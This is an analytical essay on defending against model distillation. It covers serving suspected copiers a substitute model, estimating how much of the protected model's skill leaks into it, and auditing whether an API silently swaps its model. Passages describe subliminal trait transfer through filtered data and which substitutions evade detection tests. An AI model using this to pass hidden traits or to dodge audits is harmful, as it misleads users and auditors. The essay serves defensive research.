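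Style changed differently as the training data increased. Before training, the imitating model used a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. This rose to 50% with 20 million tokens and 81% with 150 million, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Reviewers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, although many of its confident answers were wrong. A provider may not need unseen pairs just to teach the substitute its model's style, because a long transcript already does that.

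These results are three years old, and conditions have changed. The models were trained for only one pass through the data, which work by Kopiczko and colleagues suggests is far too little. The starting models were weak by current standards, and Gudibande and colleagues themselves found that a better starting model helped more than extra data. The amount of data has also grown. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba contained 500 tokens of answer, the total would be about 75 billion tokens, 500 times the largest set in the 2023 experiments.

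At that scale, the closest evidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens, and the teacher's own loss. It builds on a formula for ordinary training:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

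N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. If β were 0.5, quadrupling the tokens would halve B/D^β, and quadrupling them again would halve it again. Once that term is small compared with A/N^α, more data hardly helps and only a larger student would do better.

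Busbridge and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher produces a stronger student only up to a point, beyond which the student cannot follow the teacher and the student's loss rises. An adversary with a small starting model might therefore gain less from the best model's answers than from a middling one's. However, the students in these experiments were trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities. A copier usually starts from a capable model and sees only text, so the fitted constants would not carry over.

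Several experiments from 2026 used amounts closer to a small transcript, and they suggest that what the pairs cover matters more than their number. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), five small models learned mathematics from either one correct answer to each of 8,739 problems or all 57,380 correct answers to those problems. For four of the models, the two training sets led to scores within 1.3 points of each other on a standard test. The fifth, Gemma-2-2B, scored 18.0% with one answer per problem and 23.2% with all of them, so extra answers can sometimes help. This supports Libon and colleagues' distinction between calls and prompts, partly because good prompts are hard to produce in large numbers.

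Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, compared two ways of choosing 1,000 queries. One used ordinary instructions. For the other, they grouped ordinary instructions by meaning and had a strong language model write new ones to represent each group. A model trained on answers to the new instructions scored 84.35% on a measure of text similarity, compared with 77.97% for one trained on answers to ordinary instructions. When they varied the number of queries from 100 to 400, the gains levelled off after about 300. But similarity of wording is close to what Gudibande and colleagues meant by style, so the levelling off may not hold for harder skills.

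In *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026), a student needed even fewer examples for the narrow task of explaining whether a case was fraudulent. It stopped improving after about a hundred examples from its teacher. Larger sets did help when the researchers then trained the student together with a second network that analysed the connections between cases. The point at which more examples stop helping can therefore depend on what the copier does next.

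The leak also depends on what each pair contains. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model solved 0.76% of a set of school mathematics problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions with only their final answers. After training on worked solutions from commercial models instead, it solved between 51.75% and 54.78%. A starting score below 1% suggests that the model often failed to present an answer in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from learning the format rather than the mathematics. On a harder set, worked solutions had a much smaller advantage, with scores of 12.09% to 16.33% compared with 11.25% for final answers alone. Even so, 100 unseen pairs with full reasoning could reveal more than 1,000 with one-word answers, and p doesn't reflect this because it counts every pair equally.

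### Screening the unseen pairs

A provider that lowers p by adding unseen pairs may not keep the leak small, even if it adds only pairs that look harmless, such as small talk or polite refusals. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* passed through filtered text, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such filtering may not control which traits a student inherits.

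The study that diluted the number sequences offers a possible check. It introduces SALVE, a method that searches for the written instruction that makes a set of answers most probable. On undiluted sequences from Qwen models with a preference for an animal, the recovered instruction named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. On the diluted mixtures, it began to name the animal at about the same dilution level at which students began to show the preference.

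SALVE also found the animal in sequences from Llama models, although Llama students trained in the standard way had hardly picked it up. The preference appeared when the researchers changed how the students trained, for instance by adjusting only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. A provider that finds no trace of an unwanted trait in its substitute has therefore tested only one way of learning from those pairs, and another might still pick up the trait. SALVE suits traits that fit into a sentence, such as a love of cats, but it is hard to imagine an instruction that would sum up how the protected model debugs a program.

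### The adversary's own mix

The share p describes the provider's data. The share of collected answers in the data an adversary trains its copy on can be very different. If a laboratory adds 100,000 collected answers to 10 million examples from other sources, they make up about 1% of its training data, while a substitute that the provider trains on only those 100,000 answers has a p of 100%. The provider chooses p but normally can't know the adversary's share.

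*DistillGuard* (2026) gives some idea of how the adversary's ratio affects the leak. It tested students trained on answers of which the provider had corrupted a fraction. The student's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, was 7.84 with 5% of the answers corrupted, 7.75 with 15% and 7.63 with 30%. The paper extrapolates that corrupting every answer would lower the score by only about one point. This is weakly supported, because it rests on three measurements and even at 30% the student had more than twice as many good answers as bad ones. Within the tested range, though, a provider that started giving a copier worse answers would do little harm to the copy if the copier already had plenty of good ones.

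Counting collected answers is difficult too, because copiers rework them. According to a Reuters investigation relayed by Mediafax, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated and processed them with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples. In a larger training mix, counting the examples instead of the original answers would roughly double the collected share.

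Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much the collected answers contribute. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, noted that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February count yet made some of China's most powerful models, which he took as a sign that distillation may matter less than policymakers assume. He wrote in July, before Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's traffic that month was much heavier, so the February count no longer describes DeepSeek's conduct. It may still apply to the models DeepSeek had released by then. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position, calling the benefits "very jagged". A laboratory that lacks its own training methods for some skill can gain a great deal from a little data, but most distillation only helps clean and refine material the laboratory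 already has.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

No published experiment appears to have varied p in a substitute and then measured what a copier gained from it. Researchers could do this with open models, since they can inspect every part of them. They would first train the protected model on 5,000 invented facts, such as the chief exports of imaginary countries. These facts would exist nowhere else, so any that appeared in a copy must have come from the protected model. Each unseen pair would contain one invented fact, and the transcript would contain none.

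The researchers would then train substitutes on three series of mixtures.

| Series | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 10,000; 9,900; 9,000; 5,000 | 0; 100; 1,000; 5,000 | 100%; 99%; 90%; 50% |
| Fixed seen pairs | 10,000 throughout | 0; 100; 1,000; 5,000 | 100%; 99%; 91%; 67% |
| Fixed unseen pairs | 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 100 throughout | 50%; 91%; 99% |

In the first series, the substitute loses seen pairs as it gains unseen ones, so either change could affect its answers. The second series removes that problem. The third tests whether diluting the same 100 unseen pairs makes them safer, as a defence based on p would assume. Each smaller set should be part of the next larger one, as in the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, so that the added pairs are the only difference. Because repetition matters so much, the researchers would also have to run each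 series twice, once with the same number of training steps for every mixture and once with the same number of passes through the data.

Testing the substitutes would show what they had learned but not what a copier could get out of them. For that, the researchers would put the same new queries to every substitute and train a second model on the answers together with the full transcript, including any seen pairs that the substitute itself had not used. They would compare three scores on the same test:

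- C₀, for a copy that learned from the substitute with p = 1;
- C₁, for a copy that learned from a substitute with unseen pairs;
- C₂, for a copy that received those unseen pairs directly.

The fraction of the unseen pairs' value that leaked is (C₁ − C₀) / (C₂ − C₀). If C₀, C₁ and C₂ were 58, 61 and 66, the substitute would have leaked 3 of 8 points, or 38%. The baseline is C₀ rather than the score of a copy trained on the transcript alone, so the fraction excludes whatever the copier gains just from having the provider train and run a model for it.

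The experiment needs both general and targeted queries, because general questions would rarely bring up an imaginary country, while a copier that had found out about the invented facts could ask for them one by one. It also needs a practical skill, such as using an unfamiliar programming tool, because models may pass on facts and skills at different rates. The researchers should then repeat the series with a starting model from the protected model's own family. If copies then picked up invented facts that had never appeared in the substitute's answers, unseen pairs would be riskier than one would judge from their visible content.

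## Do answers stay consistent when the substitute takes over, and can the user tell?

A substitute can give the suspect familiar answers in a familiar style without leaking anything, because the suspect already has examples of both. But it can't match the protected model on new, difficult tasks unless it has the skills the provider wants to withhold. Limiting leakage therefore conflicts with keeping the switch unnoticed.

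### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose the suspect once asked how many zeros come at the end of 100 factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the protected model correctly answered 24. After the switch, the substitute's answers could match the protected model's in four ways:

1. It gives the same answer to a repeated query. Asked again in the same words, it answers 24.
2. It gives an answer with the same meaning to a reworded query. Asked how many times 10 divides 100 factorial, it also answers 24.
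3. It writes in the same style and at the same length, for instance with a short derivation and the result on its own line.
4. It succeeds as often on new hard tasks. It finds the 49 zeros of 200 factorial, and solves harder problems that are not in the transcript, as often as the protected model would.

Training on the transcript helps most with repeated queries, since the old answers are in the training data. But the substitute can reproduce an answer's result much more easily than its exact wording. If it samples its words and gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of 99%, it reproduces the full text only about 5% of the time.

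Reworded queries are harder to answer consistently, because a substitute that has memorised the answer to one phrasing may fail on another. Having many variations of the same prompt from the suspect helps, as in the campaigns Anthropic described. The provider can also reword old queries and check whether the substitute's answers still mean the same.

The substitute easily picks up the protected model's style if it trains on full answers, but only for the kinds of query in the transcript. If a suspect has only asked for programs, neither the suspect nor the substitute has an example of how the protected model writes a letter of condolence.

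On new hard tasks, the substitute can use only what it learned from the transcript and what its starting model could already do. More training passes over the same question-and-answer pairs may improve its performance, but at some point the provider would have to add something the suspect doesn't have to improve it further.

### Sending stored answers instead

The provider could also skip the training and resend the old answer from the transcript whenever the suspect repeats a query. This reveals nothing new about the protected model, but it can't answer new queries.

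| Kind of consistency | Stored answers | Substitute trained on the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated query | Exact | Close, especially for short answers |
| Reworded query | Only if the software matches queries by meaning | Often, if the transcript contains similar wordings |
| Style and length | Exact on old queries, nothing for new ones | Good on familiar kinds of query |
| New hard tasks | None | Only as far as the skill has already leaked |

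Some companies reuse answers in this way to save computing power. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that the provider Fireworks AI disclosed "semantic caching", which matches queries by meaning. Such matching can return a wrong answer. For example, asking how many zeros 200 factorial ends with differs by only one digit from asking the same about 100 factorial, but the stored answer of 24 is correct only for 100 factorial.

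Exact repetition can itself look odd. If the protected model normally gives the same answer as before 90% of the time, it would repeat all 29 old answers less than 5% of the time. A long answer repeated word for word would stand out even sooner.

If a provider uses stored answers for repeated questions and the substitute for everything else, the suspect could reword an old question and get an answer that contradicts the first. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar risk for providers that store data to hide a change of model, because inconsistencies may appear elsewhere.

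### The protected model's agreement with itself

The protected model samples its words and doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so we can't judge the substitute by whether it always repeats the old answer.

Answers can still vary when the model is set to always choose the most probable token. Chauvin and colleagues explain that providers process several customers' requests together, and that the other requests in the batch slightly change the results of the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer.

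In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to several services that offered two open models, and compared the answers with those from copies they ran themselves. The answers never matched exactly, even though the services and the copies all chose the most probable token at each step. A customer who expected identical text would have accused every service of using the wrong model.

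The baseline is therefore self-agreement, the probability that two independent answers from the protected model to the same query agree. The tester first has to define agreement, for instance as reaching the same final number or conclusion. The comparison of list use between ChatGPT and its imitators relied on the same kind of baseline.

A substitute can agree with the old answers more often than the protected model does. Suppose the protected model answers a question with "yes" 95% of the time and "no" 5% of the time. Two of its answers, sampled independently, match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. A substitute that always answers "yes" matches a randomly chosen old answer 95% of the time. A test that checks only for a fall in agreement would miss this change, so a thorough test has to compare how often each model gives each answer.

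### How many repeated queries reveal the switch

Suppose self-agreement is 90% and the substitute agrees with the old answers 82% of the time. A customer repeats n old queries and counts the matches. The customer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the model has not changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing when it has. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, the number of queries is

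n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.82 × 0.18)) / (0.90 − 0.82))²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve with 5% and 20% of cases above them. The numerator is 0.493 + 0.323 = 0.816, and dividing it by 0.08 and squaring the result gives about 105 queries. On average, the protected model would match about 94 or 95 of the 105 old answers, and the substitute would match about 86. The customer would suspect a change at 89 matches or fewer.

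Large campaigns send far more queries than that in a day, so one that checked for an eight-point gap would find it. A smaller gap takes more queries to find. If the substitute agreed 88% of the time, the same test would need about 1,470.

The calculation assumes that the queries are independent, but variations of a single prompt tend to match or fail together. If the queries came in families of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the customer would need 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many, or about 315. The calculation also assumes that the customer knows the 90% exactly. A customer who had to estimate it from an equal number of repeats before the switch would need about 232 queries before and 232 after.

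The provider can do the same calculation in advance. If the suspect has repeated enough queries, the provider can measure from the transcript how consistently the protected model answered them, then compare the substitute's answers with those same recorded answers. This requires no new answers from the protected model, so it leaks nothing.

### How customers check which model an API serves

Researchers have studied this problem to help ordinary customers. A company that sells access to a well-known model can save money by serving a cheaper one without telling customers, who see only text.

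Gao and colleagues test whether two sets of answers come from the same source. If P is the reference model and Q the model behind the API, their measure of the distance between them is

(similarity within P) + (similarity within Q) − 2 × (similarity between P and Q)

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the yes-or-no example, identical answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, so the distance is 0.905 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.005. The distance would be zero if both models gave "yes" at the same rate, so this measure detects the substitute that agrees too well. Long texts are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. They judge whether a distance is too large to be chance by calculating the distance between many pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

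They first tried the test on open models that they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77.4% against models they had compressed to run more cheaply or marked with a hidden statistical pattern. It also detected a model trained on only 1,000 further examples with a power above 50%. The test prompts asked the model to continue passages from Wikipedia, but extra training on programming still changed the answers.

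Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test distinguished almost every pair with 100% power. Only pairs within the Llama family were harder, with power of about 75% for some. A substitute that starts from an unrelated model is this kind of replacement, although training it on the transcript would bring its answers closer to the protected model's.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost a dollar or less. Answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. The test can't identify the cause of a difference or prove that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers, warns that a pass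 covers only the samples tested.

Cai and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that no software method available at the time was reliable against a determined provider. They compared several methods, mostly on a subtle substitution, a compressed version of the same model. Classifiers that recognise a model by its writing had told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work, but did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed version. Asking the model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. The equality test lost nearly all its power when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

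The method they considered most robust uses special hardware, called a trusted execution environment, to certify which program and weights produced an answer. In their test, it reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%. But the provider has to offer it, and a provider that did could not secretly replace the certified model with a substitute.

### Tests that compare a service with its own past

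A suspect that has collected answers from the protected model is like a customer who wants to know whether a service has changed since last month. Two papers by a French group address this case.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the customer repeatedly sends a single letter and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which some services return on request. Averaging these probabilities revealed changes as small as one step of further training. The researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 a year for each service. They asked four of the companies about this. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. The method worked for only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, because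 the rest did not return probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement. They looked for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so a model that used to alternate between two tokens begins to use only one. With five prompts, each answered 50 times for reference and three times later, the test scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of further training, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged 8 of 53 live services within 23 days. One company's public records confirmed one case, in which it had redirected customers to an entirely different model.

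These tests detect any change, including new hardware or an ordinary upgrade, so a customer can't conclude from a change alone that the provider has become suspicious. But routine changes would only partly hide a substitution, because an upgrade normally reaches every customer, while a substitute would reach only the suspect's accounts.

### Newer tests and honest variation

Honest services may run the same model at different temperatures, discourage repeated words, or add standing instructions of their own, all of which alter the text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, calibrated their test to tolerate such settings. It measures how improbable each answer is under a copy of the advertised model that the customer runs, adjusts for the single temperature that best fits all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still very improbable.

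The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. The researchers then simulated services that sent a tenth of their requests to another model, which they call dilution to distinguish it from full substitution. With 200 requests, the test's power to detect dilution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and setting. When two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had to tolerate the same variation in honest services, they had no power in the settings where the researchers compared them.

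The previous release of the advertised model was the hardest to detect. In one setting with long answers, the test never had more than 7% power to detect it, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. An earlier version of the protected model would therefore be the least noticeable substitute, but it would also have many of the skills the provider wants to withhold.

Mei and colleagues' method and the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both need the weights of the advertised model, so customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT can't use them. They could use the test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which needs only text from the suspected service and from a trusted one.

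The audit asks very simple questions, such as picking a number at random from a list. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and these differ from one model to the next. The researchers collected 1,000 reference answers to each of five such questions, and each audit used 50 new answers to each, or 250 in all. They tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 recent models, substituting one model for the other. For the four models whose costs they examined, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The method can also estimate what share of requests went to another model if the customer has reference answers from that model. Simulations supported these estimates, but a customer could not get reference answers from a private substitute.

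The test treats the answers to each question as independent. It can also flag a service that has changed only its settings, and for some models even minor changes were enough. Still, the result is a problem for a provider that hopes to hide a substitute. If the transcript contains no requests for random numbers, the substitute will probably keep choosing many of the numbers its starting model chose most often, and 250 trivial questions could reveal it, however well it writes programs.

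### Why low leakage shows on hard tasks

A provider could in principle bring the substitute's habits closer to the protected model's and leak almost nothing of value, because a habit such as preferring the number 7 is of little use to a copier. The answers used for this would still count as unseen pairs. Narrowing the visible gap on hard tasks is different, because that gap is the capability the provider is withholding.

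In the earlier example, the starting model scored 40, the protected model 80 and the substitute 58. If the suspect can check answers, for instance by running programs, and knows that the service previously solved 80% of such tasks, the formula for repeated queries also gives the number of new tasks needed to reveal the drop to 58%.

| Share of the gap the substitute has closed | Its score | New tasks needed to notice |
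|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58 | about 24 |
| 70% | 68 | about 77 |
| 90% | 76 | about 650 |
| 95% | 78 | about 2,500 |

If training on the transcript can close at most 45% of the gap, the provider stays in the first row, and two dozen independent tasks are enough to detect the switch. To reach the third row, the provider has to give the substitute skills that the suspect could not have learned from the transcript, and the suspect can then collect examples of those skills from the substitute's answers. Sending the hard queries to the protected model would also keep the score up, but it would give the suspect the answers it most wants.

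Keeping answers consistent doesn't conflict with limiting leakage if training on the transcript alone closes 95% of the gap between the starting model and the protected model. The substitute then seems almost the same as the protected model and leaks nothing new, but there is little left to protect. There is no conflict on easy tasks either, because the starting model already does them about as well as the protected model. This doesn't help the provider much against a suspect that mainly sends difficult programming work.

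*KBF* (2026) provides some evidence that questions near the limit of a model's ability are good at telling models apart, though it tested only knowledge, not problem-solving. It asks questions at the edge of what the advertised model knows, which a cheaper model often answers differently. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models.

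General measures of similarity are less informative about skill. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their programming scores. Two models can fail at the same problems in different ways, so their answers differ even though their scores match. A provider that checks only whether the substitute's text resembles the protected model's may therefore miss a drop in quality that the suspect's own tests would reveal immediately.

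How soon the suspect notices depends on whether it checks the answers. A suspect that trains only on programs that run correctly would see the share of usable answers fall without running any extra tests. For essays or legal analysis, there may be no quick check. If the suspect also uses the service to grade answers, as Zhipu and Xiaomi did, the substitute would be grading its own work and might miss some of its mistakes.

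## What happens to collected pairs when the protected model itself is updated?

Providers replace their models every few months. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) counts five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. A campaign that runs for half a year can therefore collect answers from several versions, and its transcript may contain two different answers to the same query, both accurate records of what the protected model answered at the time.

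### Training on two answers to one query

Suppose a transcript holds 100 answers to one query. The old version answered "A" 70 times, and the new version answered "B" 30 times. If a substitute gives "A" the probability q, its average cross-entropy loss on these pairs is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The minimum, about 0.61, is at q = 0.7, so training moves the substitute towards a 70/30 split, although neither version ever varied its answer. A substitute that samples its answers will then agree with the current model 30% of the time, and one that always chooses the most probable answer will never agree with it. The same happens to a copy that an adversary trains on the unsorted pairs.

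When the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, training on a mix of old and new answers to the same query averages them. If an update changed the first weight of the four-weight model from 3 to 5, then 70 old answers and 30 new ones to the query (1, 0, 0, 0) would give a weight of 3.6, which is wrong for both versions. A language model is less likely to blend answers because it writes one token at a time. Once its first few tokens match the old version's answer, the rest of that answer becomes the most probable continuation.

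Real models do not always reproduce the frequencies in their data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models of up to about 3 billion weights trained on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. Language models tend to prefer the correct solution, although matching the frequencies would give it a probability of only 50%. By one measure, this preference disappeared in the larger models when the false solutions followed a learnable pattern. An old protected model's mistakes may well follow such a pattern, since a single model made them all.

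*Imprinting* (2026) came closer to the case of mixed versions. It trained students on answers from two variants of Qwen3-32B, the ordinary one and one that was more accepting of harm. The questions stayed the same while the ordinary variant's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The students generally became more careful about harm as the share rose, but not in proportion. One student was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only on the ordinary variant once half its answers came from that variant. Another needed 75%, the share at which both students were most careful.

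Training on a mixture can also affect a model without showing in its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. Without reasoning, its behaviour shifted steadily as that share grew. A provider that trains a substitute on pairs from different versions should therefore test it with reasoning on and off.

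### The provider's choices

The provider can train a separate substitute on each version's pairs, or train a single substitute on all the pairs with a version label added to each query. If the old version answered a query "A" and the new one answered it "B", the labels let the single substitute learn both answers, while still learning from everything the versions have in common.

Another option is to give recent pairs more weight. If each new pair counts w times, the probability of "B" in the example approaches 30w / (70 + 30w). A weight of 10 raises it from 30% to 81%, and a weight of 21 raises it to 90%. Such heavy repetition may make the substitute memorise a small number of new answers.

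The provider can also leave the contradictions in the training data, which may be the most realistic way to estimate what a less careful adversary would learn. All nine providers that *Silent Updates* (2026) examined offer version-specific model names, but only two publish a central list of which dated versions general names such as "gpt-5" currently point to. An adversary that used a general name might not be able to sort its answers by version. It could still guess the date of an update from a sudden change in the answers, so the provider should also test a substitute trained on sorted answers and base its estimate on the better of the two substitutes.

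A replacement should behave like the latest version the suspect has seen. The suspect saw the answer change from "A" to "B", so a model that went back to "A" 70% of the time would look broken. None of these choices adds unseen pairs, but the version labels can reveal information if the provider never announced the update. The date of one unannounced update can reveal only a few bits, as can the timing of a switch to the substitute. If the suspect named the version in its requests, the labels reveal nothing new.

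### How much answers change between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. On a second task, counting the "happy numbers" in an interval, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and 67.6% of its final answers changed. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) The older GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks over the same period.

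GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its steps, and its average response on happy numbers shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10. In June it called almost every number composite, which was correct about half the time because half the test numbers were composite. The lower scores may therefore reflect a change in how it answered more than lost ability. Randomness explains little of the change. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues found a single version's answers differed between repeated runs only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

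A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, and counted a change as reliable if it exceeded 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, it rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% reliably improved and 12.7% reliably got worse, though the number that got worse could be due to chance.

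Transcripts often contain only one answer per query from each version, which makes real changes hard to identify. Cacioli's comparison of single answers from the two Llama versions missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

Judgements can shift even more than factual answers. Guo had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of a small sample as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5 rated only 12% that way. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. Repeating the review with the same version changed the verdict on only one paper in the small sample. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, so the newer version ranked papers similarly but applied a stricter standard. This matters for extraction because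 a copy trained on grades from both versions would learn two different standards, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against set criteria.

Some differences between versions are matters of habit. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all removed the test functions from Rust programs, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. All four versions could write correct Rust, so an adversary who checked only whether the programs worked would keep both kinds of answer in the training data.

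Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 gave very different results through the API in early October 2025 than in mid-August. In daily tests for *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff on six days in September, and its comments on those days were about 16% longer. The researchers suspect that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration on those days. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found drift between June and August even in a model pinned to one version, and recommends recording dates as well as model names.

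### Negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (questions the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all questions)

Even retraining the same design causes negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

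To reduce the rate of negative flips, Yan and colleagues added to the usual training loss a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs. In their main setting, the penalty was six times as heavy on images that the old model had classified correctly, a method they call focal distillation. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced negative flips further, to 1.70%, but meant running all 16 on every image. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the networks' weights into a single model worked as well as averaging their outputs, and only that one model has to be run.

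*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models by training a small addition to the new model's weights. The method pulls the model being trained towards the new version's probabilities when it predicts the next token correctly, and towards the old version's when it predicts wrongly. The table shows results from both papers. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

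| Update and test | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips with the method | New model's accuracy, ordinary → with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 retrained, images | 6.44% | 2.35% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, images | 4.89% | 2.92% | 74.2% → 73.5% |
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 10.27% | 6.10% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 3.09% | 3.33% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
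| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 5.88% | 4.17% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 2.01% | 1.97% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model solved only 3.4% of the problems, so making the new model more like it did more harm than good.

These methods use the old model's probabilities, which a text transcript does not contain. The provider can still apply the principle when training a substitute by keeping old answers that pass a public check, such as running the program, even where a newer answer exists. The provider should not let the current model choose which answers to keep, since those choices could leak information about that model.

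Predicting flips without checking the answers is difficult. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested signals, such as the new model's confidence, on six updates of open models, and none was best for every task. Sheng and Lu also ran three trials in which they sent the riskiest 10% of queries back to the old model, but only one trial produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

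### Does an update protect the provider?

Updating the protected model can lower a copy's fidelity to it, but the copy keeps all its skills. The gap recovered can then give a false impression of safety. Suppose the protected model scored 70 before an update and 80 afterwards, while the starting model scores 40 and the substitute 58. The gap recovered falls from 18/30 = 60% to 18/40 = 45%, although the adversary can still do everything it could before. The provider should therefore also record the substitute's score.

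Old pairs may even help a copier learn tasks that the new model does badly. In the Llama 1 to 2 update, the two ordinary versions scored 72.7% and 72.9% on HellaSwag, and the model that learned from both scored 79.5%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that it combined knowledge from the two versions, though its extra training may also have helped. GPT-4's March 2023 answers, which included long worked solutions, were probably better training material than its ten-character answers from June. An update that shortens answers or hides reasoning can make future pairs less useful to a copier, but it has no effect on those already collected.

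A stronger version also gives the adversary something new to collect, which would explain MiniMax's rapid move to a new Claude model. In its account of the move, Anthropic does not name the model or estimate what MiniMax gained. Just over half of MiniMax's traffic presumably still went to older models, which suggests that MiniMax still found their answers useful or that those models were cheaper.

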